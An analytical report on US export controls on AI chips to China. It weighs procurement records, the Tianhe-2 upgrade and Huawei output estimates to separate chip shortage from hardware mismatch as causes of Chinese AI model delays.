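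Award notices can also be too vague to show what the buyer ordered. In June 2026 a supercomputing centre in Jinan chose a supplier for two Nvidia products, a graphics card and a small desktop AI computer, at a total price of 148,500 yuan. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the notice gave the quantity only as "one batch" and did not specify whether the card was the standard version, which needs an export licence, or the version Nvidia makes for China.

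Acceptance notices would be the most useful documents for studying delay, because the time from award to acceptance covers delivery, installation and testing. But the published studies rely almost entirely on tenders and awards.

### Military requests before and after the controls

*Silicon Twist*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a baseline from before the first American chip rule. CSET researchers examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, or about four per contract. The count includes GPUs and chips that customers can rewire for a particular task.

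American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or other Chinese companies. So, at least in their public purchases, these buyers had little reason to combine two suppliers' accelerators in 2020.

In a later CSET report, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and language models, then read a large subset. They mostly set aside requests for semiconductors, so the report is about what the military wants AI to do rather than which chips it buys.

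According to the report, buyers planned most of the projects with fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The requests are no longer online, and the report omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the projects finished on time.

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) describes hundreds of military requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. Another unit wanted to rent supercomputer time and required a supplier that could provide V100 or A100 chips. Many of the documents also required domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from the requests how many American chips the military uses.

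The largest count of procurement records by chip model comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records list a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

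The study starts in 2019, but the United States only began to control the A100 in October 2022, so some of the chip's 177 records may date from when it was still legal to export. WireScreen says the A800's 70 records accumulated in the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could sell that chip to China, so buyers evidently turned to it quickly.

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that some of the records document suppliers' agreement to deliver Nvidia chips, but none documents the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the study, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is too strong for any single order in the records, but it would be surprising if suppliers had filled none of several hundred requests.

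Other tenders suggest that military buyers have begun to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington policy institute, analysed several hundred military tenders from six months of 2025. He found that the military was making more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese-made hardware, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. The foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes one contractor whose computing systems run mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips.

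Reuters could not confirm the shift, but Taipei Times reports that Reuters' own search of tenders and patents also found demand for Huawei chips among organisations linked to the military. CSET had found no such orders in 2020. The studies used different records and search methods, so they are fair evidence of a change but not of its size. A contractor that uses only Huawei's hardware has substituted it for other suppliers' chips.

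### Purchases by universities and research institutes

Records from universities more often include contract awards. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 briefing by the American non-profit research organisation C4ADS, covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted chips worth 11,942,350 yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each. The buyers were in at least six cities, and the chips were often a small part of a larger order.

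One of the buyers was the government research institute CAICT, which awarded a contract for four A100s.

The total of 56 could be too low or too high. C4ADS (2026) explains in its full report, published in September, that it counted only chips the documents explicitly mention, so the true number is almost certainly higher. But one of the four cases in the July briefing is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, and the university had not yet awarded a contract. The 56 may therefore include chips that a buyer had only requested.

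The result also depends heavily on which records researchers search. A second analysis by WireScreen (2026) found 54 procurements involving advanced AI hardware at a single university, Tsinghua, over seven months from November 2025. WireScreen counted purchases rather than chips, included newer gaming cards, and drew no conclusion about whether suppliers delivered the hardware. Even with those differences, the 54 purchases at one university suggest that the 56 chips counted for the whole country are a small sample.

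Reuters has reviewed procurement records several times. Its January 2024 review, carried by The Straits Times as *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, covers more than 100 tenders in which state bodies procured A100s. Most purchases were small. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six A100s to train a model, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one. According to the article, dozens of Chinese buyers had "bought and taken receipt of" Nvidia chips since the restrictions began. Few other reviews claim evidence of delivery.

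In a review three months later, Reuters counted only tenders with an announced winner. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that ten buyers acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, soon after the United States widened its controls. The contracts were worth between 71,500 and 1.86 million yuan. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used older stock.

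A seller with a full warehouse can deliver on time for months after new supplies have stopped, so prompt deliveries just after a new rule would be weak evidence of how long buyers waited a year later.

Later reviews found the same pattern of small orders. In March 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Standard that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two more had sought similar servers, but Reuters could not tell whether they got them. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on an American export blacklist, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies.

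*China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes a separate Bloomberg review, which found that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or defence industry had sought access to H200s. The article adds that the records often point to rented computing power or a single server with eight GPUs.

Most of the documented university purchases are too small to provide evidence about mismatched hardware in a large training cluster, even if every delivery date were public. A buyer of one server has no network between servers to test and no second supplier's chips to connect.

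In July 2026, The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with procurement records from WireScreen's database. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers, with an average contract of about 1.7 million yuan. Not every contract included Nvidia products. Because the review used WireScreen's data, it does not independently confirm WireScreen's own studies.

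### Orders that combine several suppliers

The clearest documented purchase from several suppliers is an award by Peking University's Health Science Centre for a medical AI platform. C4ADS lists three products in a single lot: an Nvidia Quantum-2 QM9700 network switch, a Dell ME5084 storage system and a Huawei FusionServer G5500 V7 server.

Although the order includes products from different makers, it probably isn't for a mixed cluster. Switches, storage and servers connect through standard interfaces, and buyers who face no export restrictions also combine makers. The listing does not name the accelerators, and the Huawei label does not mean they are Ascend chips, because FusionServers can hold other companies' accelerator cards. If the server contains Nvidia cards, the chips and the network come from the same supplier, and programs can use CUDA and NCCL as usual.

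Export controls probably did not force this combination either. C4ADS notes that the switch is subject to American controls, yet the university ordered it from an American designer. A buyer forced to mix parts would more likely have replaced the restricted one with a Chinese one.

The award does not show how the platform performs, when the university accepted it or whether it was late. Storage alone can delay a cluster, as it did when a start-up on Lablup's all-Nvidia system took eight hours. A researcher would need Peking University's test results to find out whether it had similar problems.

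Supplier names in other records can mislead in a different way. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Chinese brands. In the Jinan award, the brand column lists a Chinese brand, although both products are Nvidia's. Counting brands would make these purchases look like a mix of Chinese and American systems, when every accelerator may come from Nvidia.

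Some orders also mix computing with unrelated goods. In late 2022, a military unit in Nanjing awarded a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan that required the contractor to supply four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China. The value of such a contract is almost useless for estimating spending on chips, and its completion date depends mostly on the building work.

### Whether the controls caused friction and shortages

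WireScreen's main conclusion about the controls is that they made buying harder but did not stop it. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) writes that they "introduced friction and shortages". WireScreen's announcement mentions failed tenders, too few suppliers and greater efforts to disguise purchases.

The best example is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute that the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing supercomputers. Costello told The New York Times that the institute appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders for American AI technology did not end in a purchase, and it had to reissue them in another form. He also said the military lowered some of its technical requirements and began buying through a wider range of companies.

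These observations support the word "friction", because repeating a tender takes staff time and delays the order, and lowering a requirement means the buyer settled for less than it wanted. They are also reasonable evidence of a shortage, since a buyer who could easily get the chips would have little reason to repeat a tender or lower its requirements.

But tenders also fail for ordinary reasons. Too few companies may bid, every bid may exceed the budget, or the buyer may change its plans. To separate these from the effect of export controls, researchers would need the share of tenders that failed before and after a rule, both for restricted chips and for similar equipment that the rule did not cover. Suppose that failures rose from 10 to 25 per cent for restricted chips and from 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary servers. The controls would then explain about 10 percentage points:

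(25 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 10

WireScreen's published findings include no such comparison. They also omit the number of days between a failed tender and the award that replaced it, which would be the simplest measure of delay in these records.

The closest thing to a measurement of the delay is Costello's remark that the military took about a year to adapt to the controls. He was describing how long a whole purchasing system needed to find new suppliers. An individual project might have lost a week or been cancelled, so we can't assume the controls delayed a typical cluster by a year.

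Jamestown's research reaches a similar conclusion to WireScreen's. In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, Cheung writes that procurement records suggest the controls on frontier chips imposed "meaningful constraints until January 2026", when the United States opened its licensing route for the H200. Such constraints could mean fewer chips, higher prices or later deliveries, so they do not necessarily indicate delays.

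A few published cases include dates for both the tender and the naming of a supplier. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked in March 2024 to rent 500 cloud servers, each with eight A100s, and a document published in April named the supplier. Sichuan University published a tender for access to an American AI service in April 2024 and named its supplier in May. Both took roughly a month to find a supplier, so restrictions did not slow the tender stage much in these cases. But both buyers were paying for a service that someone else already operated, so they had no hardware to install or network to test.

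All of this evidence concerns the order stage, so it points to hardware shortages. A buyer has no reason to publish a new tender when two communication libraries fail to work together, so even a complete count of failed tenders would miss most delays caused by mismatched hardware.

### Nvidia's reply about scale

Nvidia argues that the purchases in these records are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the Chinese military requested. He also said China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses. In a statement to The Wire China, the company called it "silly" to suggest that the military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

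The comparison is fair for frontier training. The 56 chips that C4ADS counted are about 0.06 per cent of 100,000. Even if each of WireScreen's 540 records had led to delivery of one eight-chip server, the total would be only about 4,300 chips, spread among many buyers over seven years.

However, 100,000 chips is a high standard of comparison. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A few of the documented orders may come close to DeepSeek's cluster. The 500 cloud servers in the Chinese university's tender would contain 4,000 A100s. The largest contract in WireScreen's study, awarded by the National University of Defense Technology for 396 million yuan, was for a cluster of 474 servers. That would be about 3,800 chips if each server held eight accelerators, but the announcement does not give the number or make of the chips.

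"A few dozen" therefore understates what buyers sought, even if some of them received only that many. The public records also leave out classified purchases. They establish a minimum number of requests but not a minimum number of chips that arrived.

Nvidia also argues, in BusinessWorld's report, that using restricted products for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. Lack of support probably does lower a cluster's availability, but Thubron notes that many Chinese businesses now repair advanced Nvidia chips, so buyers have some alternative to the manufacturer. No procurement study compares how often supported and unsupported servers work.

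Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said in the January 2024 Reuters review that nobody should expect the controls to stop every small purchase, and that their main aim was to make large clusters difficult to build. Dozens of small university orders don't show whether the controls have succeeded by that standard, because private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance build most of China's large clusters and do not have to publish their purchases in the same way.

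### Tenders for civilian computing centres

Records from civilian computing centres are more relevant to large clusters, but researchers have studied them much less. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, carried in NDTV's *Explained* (2025), includes two large projects.

In July 2025 a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in eastern China, published a tender for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s. The supplier had to deliver them by the end of the year, at most six months later. A dated acceptance notice would show whether the supplier met that deadline.

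Even then, it would be hard to tell why a delivery was late. The cause might be the American licence policy for the H200, the reported Chinese order against foreign chips in state-funded data centres, or a supplier that had promised too much. Mismatched hardware would be an unlikely cause, since all 384 chips were to be the same type.

The second project does involve several types of chip. A June 2025 tender in Urumqi, in China's far west, outlined a computing hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C, for a planned total of 20,000 petaflops.

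Those numbers do not fit together well. At the H200's peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, 8,000 of them would provide about 7,900 petaflops. If each Huawei server held eight chips, as in CloudMatrix 384, the 4,500 servers would add about 28,000. The total is about 36,000 petaflops, nearly twice what was planned, without counting any gaming cards. Perhaps the servers hold fewer chips, or the planners rated them differently. Either way, the tender looks more like an outline of goals than a finished design.

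The tender is also weak evidence that the buyer would mix GPU types within one training run. Each of the three types could easily form its own cluster, with the gaming cards serving finished models and the H200s training new ones.

Company filings can fill some of the gaps. The Wire China found a securities filing about a 1.1 billion yuan deal from November 2025, in which a newly founded company agreed to supply computing equipment to a listed arm of the China Development Bank. Researchers can learn what happened after a contract was awarded if a listed company reports that a large contract is late or cancelled.

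None of these studies follows a set of civilian or telecom projects from tender to acceptance. They do not report how many bids failed, how often buyers changed the specifications or how many days passed between award and acceptance. The procurement evidence therefore does not measure the delay caused by mismatched hardware, and the lack of a measurement does not mean the delay is small.

### Records that would measure the delay

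A useful study would need several facts about each cluster:

- the supplier of the accelerators, network, storage and main software
- the dates of the tender, any repeat tender, the award and each change to the specifications
- the date on which the last chips arrived
- the dates of the first network test, acceptance and the first full training run
- the results of the acceptance test, including how many servers took part

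The most important date is that of the last delivery, because it separates the wait for chips from the work of getting them running. Suppose uniform clusters took an average of 45 days from last delivery to acceptance, while clusters of similar size with two suppliers' chips took 80. The 35-day difference would be a first estimate of the delay caused by mismatch. Counting from the contract award would also include delays from chip shortages, which could easily add several months to either group.

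Companies with less money or fewer skilled engineers may be more likely to buy whatever chips they can get, and they might take longer to build a cluster even with uniform hardware. To isolate the effect of mixing chips, researchers would have to compare buyers with similar experience, or compare uniform and mixed clusters built by the same buyer.

Acceptance dates can also hide problems. A buyer might accept a cluster after testing each supplier's servers separately, then spend months trying to run one model across all of them. An acceptance report would show this problem if it gave the speed of an all-reduce across the whole cluster, or the number of tokens the cluster processes per second on a standard model, instead of only peak petaflops.

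Telecom companies' tenders may be the best place to start because, when several suppliers win parts of the same tender, one buyer tests similar orders in the same period and under the same contract terms. Comparing the time from delivery to acceptance for each supplier would show how much longer a switch to a new system takes. Measuring the extra delay from mixing systems would also require a site where the buyer used two of them together in a single run.

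## How much of the delay comes from mismatch

Chip shortages have probably delayed Chinese AI models more than mismatched hardware has. Engineers and executives at several companies blame a lack of computing power for slower releases, while DeepSeek's R2 is the only late model whose delay insiders have blamed on another supplier's chips. The export-control delay with the clearest dates came earlier, when the builders of Tianhe-2, a scientific supercomputer, had to design a replacement for Intel's chips.

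### The upgrade of Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, China, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, with a peak speed of 54.9 petaflops. It combined ordinary Intel processors with Intel accelerators called Xeon Phi. According to one article from TOP500, which ranks the fastest supercomputers, the operators planned to double the machine to 110 petaflops during 2015 with more of the same parts. Another article describes a plan to exceed 100 petaflops in 2016 with the next version of Xeon Phi.

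In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence for these shipments. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, quotes Intel's statement that the department then refused its application. In February 2015 the department also blacklisted the Guangzhou centre and the machine's developer, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), because of concerns about nuclear research.

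NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and hoped to install it by 2016. In September 2017 the upgrade was only about a quarter complete, and the operators expected to finish it by November. These details come from a report by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who attended a conference in Guangzhou that month, as summarised by HPCwire (2017).

| | Original plan | NUDT's replacement plan | Upgrade as of September 2017 |
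|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Intel Xeon Phi | Matrix-2000 | Matrix-2000 |
| Completion | 2015 or 2016 | 2016 | Expected November 2017 |
| Peak speed | 100 to 110 petaflops | More than 100 petaflops | 94.97 petaflops |

The upgrade was therefore one to two years late, depending on which original date is correct. NUDT had begun planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban, so a buyer with no chip already in planning would probably have needed longer. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) confirms that the machine narrowly missed its goal of 100 petaflops.

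NUDT replaced all the Xeon Phis with Matrix-2000s, so no calculation had to be split between two makers' accelerators. The 35,584 Matrix-2000s supply 87.5 of the 94.97 petaflops (35,584 × 2.4576 trillion operations per second). Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reports that the original Intel processors stayed in place and connected to the new accelerators through PCIe.

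The lost time went into designing and making a chip and writing software for it. NUDT needed a driver, a small operating system for the accelerator, and support for two common programming standards, OpenMP and OpenCL. Dongarra thought two years was impressively fast for all this. He did not say how much of that time the software took, so even this well-documented case has no separate figure for the delay caused by changing platforms.

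### The argument in five premises

The argument that mismatched hardware delays AI models has five premises:

1. Export controls stop buyers from getting the system they prefer.
2. Those buyers turn to other suppliers.
3. The replacements fit together poorly.
4. The poor fit slows the building of the cluster.
5. The slower build delays the models.

Mismatch delayed a particular model only if all five premises are true. Export controls can delay the model even if the third premise is false, because the buyer may have too few chips.

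Tianhe-2 and the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad both support the first premise. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The main objection is that the Chinese government blocks the same chips. Reuters reported on 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, although it held some American licences.

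There is good evidence that buyers turn to other suppliers. In March 2026, RTHK (2026) carried a Reuters report that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's new Ascend 950PR after testing it. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the related Ascend 950DT in Inner Mongolia. But a company can buy Huawei's chips without training on them. As of September, DeepSeek wanted the 950DTs for inference and had no plans to train on them, although later reports linked its V5 model to Ascend chips. Companies can also look elsewhere for Nvidia chips, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has increased its efforts to rent them in Europe.

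Tests of mixed clusters and the low utilisation of Ascend chips running untuned programs support the third premise. Blablová and Rahman add that developers often complain of frequent crashes and poor documentation in CANN. The objection is that few developers seem to combine different suppliers' chips, and the parts of a cluster built entirely by Huawei work well together once the program is ready. The move to Huawei may also be getting easier. Reuters' sources said technology companies were happier with the 950PR partly because it was more compatible with CUDA.

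Blablová and Rahman also describe fragmentation that involves no technical mismatch. They calculated in 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, about 260 times the number needed to train the largest Llama 3 model. But dozens of developers shared those chips and used many of them for inference, so each developer's largest training run was small compared with the total supply, even if every cluster was uniform.

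The main evidence for the fourth premise is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips. But mismatched hardware need not delay a cluster if engineers can solve the problems during construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia through satellite images and other records. The centre's buildings took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. A team could spend 60 days of that time adapting its software on a few servers without delaying the cluster.

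The same images show how hard it is to find the cause of a delay from outside. In February 2025, Building 1 was structurally complete, and Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers. Building 1 was running by June, but Building 4 was not running until May 2026. Late cooling towers, late chips, or both may have delayed Building 4. Mixing suppliers is an unlikely cause, since Epoch AI estimates that the site uses only Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

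Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, that new releases had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because of a shortage of computing power. There is also a second explanation for R2's delay. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek had delayed its latest model to avoid the slow service that Moonshot's users were complaining about. If so, DeepSeek was short of chips for running the model. Both accounts could be true, since a faulty training run and a shortage of chips for serving users could each have delayed the release.

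A slower build also doesn't always delay the model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, six months apart. A developer with too little computing power can keep to its schedule by training a smaller model or improving an old one. The shortage then lowers the model's quality, which a count of late releases doesn't measure.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

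Two people with knowledge of Huawei's plans told Reuters in March that the company would ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. Later articles repeat the figure and may rely on the same two people. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for the year at 1.5 million chips, based on the memory available for each type.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
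| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million for Nvidia's output. The comparison uses peak speeds, which exclude the further losses that less mature software would cause, so it measures shortage but not mismatch.

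The supply for training is smaller still. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, and its memory has half the bandwidth of the older 910C's. That leaves 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, and DeepSeek's planned order alone would take half of the 950DTs. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, is already running at 98 per cent of capacity.

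American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment are a major cause of these limits. If shortage turns out to cause most of the delay, export controls would still matter, but mainly because they reduce the number of chips and less because they force buyers to combine parts that work poorly together.

The Horinger data centre shows the effect on a single site. By August 2026 it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and used 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. The *Journal*, citing Epoch AI, puts this at around 7 per cent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the United States. Epoch AI lists a Google site with about 80,000 H100 equivalents as the world's largest in August 2024, so Horinger reached that size two years later. Since then, the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months.

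The *Journal* also reports that Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at Horinger. That conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that the first Ascend 950s will go into a building due in early 2028. Either way, a site with 81,000 H100 equivalents has about five times the computing power that Meta used for Llama 3. One developer could train a very large model with the whole site, but no customer could do so if the site were divided among many.

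### Dividing a delay between shortage and mismatch

When a company has too few chips and also uses them less efficiently, the two problems multiply. Suppose it planned to train a model in 100 days on 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. It gets only 5,000 chips of equal peak speed from another supplier, and they run at 28 per cent:

100 × (10,000 ÷ 5,000) × (40 ÷ 28) ≈ 286 days

| Situation | Length of run | Added days |
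|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100 days | – |
| Half the chips, normal utilisation | 200 days | 100 |
| All the chips, lower utilisation | 143 days | 43 |
| Half the chips, lower utilisation | 286 days | 186 |

Shortage alone adds 100 days, mismatch alone adds 43, and the combination of the two adds another 43. Fixing either problem would also remove the days caused by the combination, so getting the missing chips would save 143 days and fixing the software would save 86. Mismatch therefore causes between 23 and 46 per cent of the delay, depending on how one assigns those shared days.

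With a milder shortage, mismatch would matter as much as the missing chips. A company that lost 30 per cent of its chips, the share of Chinese computing power that Hutong Research estimates is overseas, would need 43 per cent more time. A fall in utilisation from 40 to 28 per cent would add the same amount of time. A company that continues to train on its remaining Nvidia chips has no mismatch, so its whole delay comes from the shortage.

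### What followed the November 2026 rule

Much of the news since the rule took effect on 19 November consists of forecasts. The events so far are mostly cancelled or suspended deals, and only one flagship model is known to have missed its date.

| Company | What has happened | What the company or its insiders predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Lost a deal to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle | Longer development of its next model |
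| Alibaba | – | Possible cut to its data-centre target; tightest supply in 2027 and 2028 |
| Z.ai | Had not released GLM-5.5 by 26 November, as planned for that month | Release in early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | 12 months or more between major models if it loses all overseas access |
| ByteDance | Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for chips it would use in Malaysia | – |

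Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that he expected slower development of the next model. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected little harm to cloud revenue, because the company's cloud mainly runs finished models and can do so on a small number of Chinese chips.

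In August 2025, Tencent's Lau said the company had enough chips for training, according to CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate*. ServerNews' *Tencent* reports that by October 2026 the company had arranged to rent 100,000 more from the American company Oracle, which withdrew in November. A stock of chips that was sufficient for one generation of models may be too small for the next, so a company can run short without losing any chips.

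In September, Alibaba announced that it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it might lower that target and its capital spending. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that he expected China's shortage to be worst in 2027 and 2028, and Alibaba to train its models mainly on its own T-Head chips in those years. Fong warns in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that manufacturing, packaging and software remain serious obstacles for such chips.

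Wu's forecast therefore involves both a shortage and a mismatch. Alibaba expects to have too little computing power, and it plans to fill part of the gap with a different system, which will need its own software. If its next models are late, outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the two caused the delay.

The rule can explain little of GLM-5.5's delay, because the rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One insider blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation (training on another model's outputs). Z.ai also uses Chinese chips, so a difficult move to new hardware could be another cause, but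 Reuters' sources do not mention such a move.

If Moonshot could no longer use any chips abroad, its major models could come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited by The Business Times. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027, about six months later than on the usual schedule. The same person described a shortage, saying that computing capacity in China could not replace what Moonshot lost. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors for training. If it uses them, it will also have to adapt its software.

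Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that distillation safeguards probably affect near-term releases, because developers use other models' answers mostly in post-training. Limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, most of the rule's effect on releases has yet to appear, and the late models of November 2026 are poor evidence of how large it will be.

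The rule could remove more computing power than Huawei adds. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Kok and colleagues, projected that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million H100s overseas by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for that year. Chinese firms may keep some of this capacity through licences, small data centres or evasion.

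### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how the gap in computing power could develop under two American policies. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government strictly enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the export licences for the H200. In both, the result for 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

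| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. By 2030, though, Chinese production matters more than American policy alone. Strict controls combined with fast Chinese expansion lead to the same gap as deals combined with slow expansion. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely.

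The assumption of fast expansion may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This estimate is not directly comparable with Rhodium Group's figures, because Epoch AI compares one year's production by two companies, while Rhodium Group counts all the chips in use.

The scenarios cover the quantity of computing power and do not estimate the effect of mismatch. If American chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation and Chinese ones at 28, a fivefold American lead on paper would be about a sevenfold lead in useful computing. This correction would matter most in scenarios where China expands fast, because more of its computing power would come from domestic chips. It would matter less where Chinese companies rent Nvidia systems from American cloud companies, since those systems are uniform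 and run the usual software.

### The case that controls fail or backfire

Critics of the controls dispute that having fewer or weaker chips delays new models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) uses Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a large mixture-of-experts model, as its main example. Tencent said it trained the model on H20s, which American rules allowed at the time. The published code used NCCL, 16-bit numbers and RDMA, which suggested recent Nvidia data-centre chips. Tencent also split the model's parameters, gradients and other training data across many chips, so no single chip had to hold them all.

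Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Their example, Tencent's use of the H20, is good evidence that a developer can train a strong model on a weakened chip. But they describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its peak arithmetic is only about 15 per cent of the H100's. Tencent must have used many more chips or accepted a longer run than it would have needed with H100s. The example also isn't evidence against delay from mismatched hardware, because the H20 kept Tencent on Nvidia's software and links.

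Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) extends the argument to later models. It says that smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the spread of smaller models have made restricting chips a less effective form of control, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. More efficient algorithms can shorten a training run, but American developers can use the same published methods on more chips. Efficiency may therefore keep a Chinese company on its own schedule without closing the gap with its American rivals.

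Some claims about efficiency confuse training with inference. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites Z.ai's GLM-4.5 running on only eight H20 chips as evidence that the export controls had failed. Running a finished model on eight chips is impressive, but training it took far more computation.

Others argue that the controls speed up China's own chip development, and Lau expects the November rule to do so. Tianhe-2 offers weak evidence for this view. The licence denial delayed its upgrade, but while NUDT was still working on it, another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest in June 2016 with Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had been developing the chips for both machines before the denial could have had much influence, so the controls may not have caused the progress.

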